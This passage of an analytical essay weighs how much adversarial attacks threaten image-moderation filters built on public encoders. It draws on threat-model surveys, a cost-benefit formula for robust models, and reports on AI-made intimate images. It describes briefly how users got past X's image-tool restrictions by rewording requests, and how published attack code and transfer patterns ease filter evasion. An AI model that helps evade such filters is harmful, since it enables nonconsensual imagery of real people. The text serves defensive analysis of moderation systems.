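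The phishing sample contains only pages that the detector was unsure about. A strong attack can make a detector confident that a page is harmless, so the experts would never have seen such a page. The sample also comes from one company in one month. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge the limits, and answered their own question about gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim for network intrusion detectors, adding that real attackers have no access to a deployed model's gradients and that outsiders can't easily query it. Neither reason applies well to a similarity filter that uses a public encoder and checks uploads from anyone.

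### What companies expose to attackers

A survey gives some idea of how much access attackers usually have. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) questioned 271 people who work with AI in industry. Only 4.1% said that outsiders could both submit inputs to their system and access the model, as an attack with full knowledge requires. 34.6% said that outsiders could submit inputs, with or without access to the model.

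Among respondents, 36.5% allowed no outside queries, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and another 16% set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range many published query attacks need. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research is often "too generous" to the attacker.

Almost half of the survey's respondents (48.1%) said they took a model from someone else and trained it further on their own data. This answer matters more for similarity filters, because an attacker may know a model closely related to one that its operator regards as private. The survey doesn't show how often that knowledge would be enough for an attack. The respondents also came from many industries and were recruited through social media and personal contacts, so the percentages may not describe content moderation.

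### When a robust model is worth its cost

If informed attacks are rare, a robust model may do more harm through everyday errors than it prevents. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turn this into a formula. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy that the robust model gives up, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model makes no more errors on attacks than on anything else. If every error costs the same, the expected errors per input are:

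ordinary model: (1 − p)(1 − A) + p

robust model: 1 − A + z

The two are equal when z = Ap. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model may lose at most 0.95 percentage points, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate.

The formula can be applied to Croce and colleagues' nearest-neighbour filter. Replacing ordinary CLIP with the robust FARE encoder lowered accuracy on harmless images from 95.4% to 92.2%. Since nearly all uploads to a typical platform are harmless, z is about 3.2 points. The robust encoder is worth using only if attacks make up more than 3.2/95.4 of uploads, or about one in 30, which is likely to be true of few platforms.

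If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the break-even point falls to about one upload in 2,900. The true point is somewhat higher, because the FARE filter also missed at least 17% of attacked pornographic images. Raff and colleagues recognise that the harm can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudster moves a loan out of a bank's reach.

They recommend that most companies try cheaper measures first. An operator can require users to register, add rules written by people, retrain the model regularly so that old attacks stop working, and have experts relabel a random sample of decisions, which also helps the operator estimate p. They make exceptions for governments, banks and other valuable targets, and for detectors that a company ships to its users. Their example is Cylance, an antivirus program with a built-in list of features that marked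 files as safe. Outsiders extracted the list and added entries from it to malicious files, which the program then accepted.

A filter built on a public encoder is much like that last exception, because outsiders can study its main component without breaking into a system. Raff and colleagues call attacks with full knowledge impractical but consider evasion with partial knowledge realistic, partly because so many image systems start from the same few networks.

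### Why missing reports are weak evidence

An incident enters a database only if somebody notices and reports it. A filter raises no alarm when it passes an altered picture, and a platform that later finds the picture has no particular reason to work out how its author made it. The absence of gradient attacks from public records is therefore equally consistent with attackers not using them and with nobody being able to tell when they do.

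Focusing on gradients can also be misleading. Nasr and colleagues point out that an attacker can instead use random search, which needs no gradient but still adapts to the defence.

Evaders' past behaviour is a poor guide to their future behaviour if attacks become easier. Apruzzese and colleagues counted 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and half had published code. Published code helps other researchers find mistakes, but it also means an evader may only have to run a program. Using ready-made patterns, such as those from the X-Transfer study, takes even less skill.

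AI agents have further reduced the skill needed to evade filters. They can often complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and adapting published attack code to a public encoder usually takes less work than that. Attackers' lack of expertise therefore protects operators less than it did in 2022, when Apruzzese and colleagues made their argument. It is unknown how many evaders use agents for this. Many may not bother while a blur or a different picture still works.

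### Altered intimate images on large platforms

Reports from 2025 and 2026 on AI-made intimate images describe much harm but little sophisticated evasion. Padilla (2026) reported for the news organisation The 19th that sexualised AI images of women and children had flooded X after its owner promoted a new image-editing feature on Christmas Eve. X then appeared to restrict some requests, but Copyleaks, which sells detection software, found in its *Follow-Up* (2026) that the misuse continued. Users often got around the restrictions by rewording their requests, which is the simplest kind of adaptation.

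Other harmful images contain little that a nudity filter could detect. *Subtlefakes* (Maiberg, 2026) describes real photographs of actresses that someone has edited slightly to make a dress more revealing or a pose more suggestive. The accounts that post them get millions of views, and X pays such accounts for attention. *Shameless Scammers Are Cashing in by Posting Fake, AI-Altered Paparazzi Shots* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports the same apparent motive behind fake photographs that change celebrities' bodies or behaviour. Neither article reports that the edits were designed to fool a filter. These pictures are harmful because they are false and their subjects did not consent, and an embedding of the picture contains no reliable sign of either.

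In *VModA*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed a moderation system around similar behaviour. They assume that people who post forbidden images use "simple yet effective tactics", such as placing the harmful part in a small detail or a collage, or implying it through style and symbols. This is an assumption rather than a count of evaders, but it agrees with what Yuan and colleagues observed.

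Better evidence exists on how easily people can obtain the tools. According to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025), ten leading websites that turn photographs of clothed people into nude images received more than 10 million visits in October 2025. Indicator also found more than 25,000 advertisements for such tools on Meta's platforms that year. *Tracing the online networks behind AI-generated nude images* (2026) describes an ongoing investigation by Kevin Butler's team at the University of Florida into how internet forums pass on the resources and know-how behind these images.

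None of these reports measures how often a similarity filter fails. Much of what they describe involved a platform that offered the editing tool, carried the advertisement or paid for the views, so a better filter would have solved only part of the problem.

### How casual and adaptive misuse add up

Whether a filter's weakness against informed attackers matters in practice depends on how many of them there are. Suppose that people make 10,000 attempts to post forbidden images, and that the filter catches 90% of casual attempts and 5% of adaptive ones. The numbers are invented, though 5% is close to what ordinary CLIP managed against partial knowledge in the tests by Croce and colleagues. If a is the adaptive share, the overall catch rate is:

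0.90 × (1 − a) + 0.05 × a

| | 1% adaptive | 30% adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Casual attempts that pass | 990 | 700 |
| Adaptive attempts that pass | 95 | 2,850 |
| All attempts that pass | 1,085 | 3,550 |
| Overall catch rate | 89.2% | 64.5% |

If 1% of 10,000 attempts are adaptive, the operator has little reason to worry about the average catch rate. Raising the catch rate for casual attempts from 90% to 95% would stop another 495 images, while raising the rate for adaptive attempts from 5% to 50% would stop only 45 more. If 30% of attempts are adaptive, the same two improvements would stop 350 and 1,350 more images, respectively.

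The two columns differ in how many people use a method that works, not in the filter or the skill of the best attacker. When someone posts an attack tool on a forum, everyone who downloads it moves from the casual group to the adaptive one. A catch rate measured before the tool appeared would then be badly out of date. A successful method can also spread widely without a tool. Among the advertisers on Tieba, 251 users posted one altered picture 4,171 times.

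The average also gives every miss the same weight, however much harm it does. Suppose that an adaptive success does 20 times as much harm as a casual one, perhaps because people who go to that much trouble tend to have a particular victim in mind. If 1% of attempts are adaptive, the catch rate would still be 89.2%, but the 95 adaptive successes would do as much harm as 1,900 casual ones, nearly twice the harm done by the 990 casual images that pass.

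An advertiser needs posts to keep getting through, so blocking most of them or closing accounts reduces profits. By the end of August 2018, 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts that had posted altered advertisements had been banned or deleted. But someone who wants to humiliate a former partner may need to get only one picture through, and closing the account afterwards doesn't remove the copies that other people have saved.
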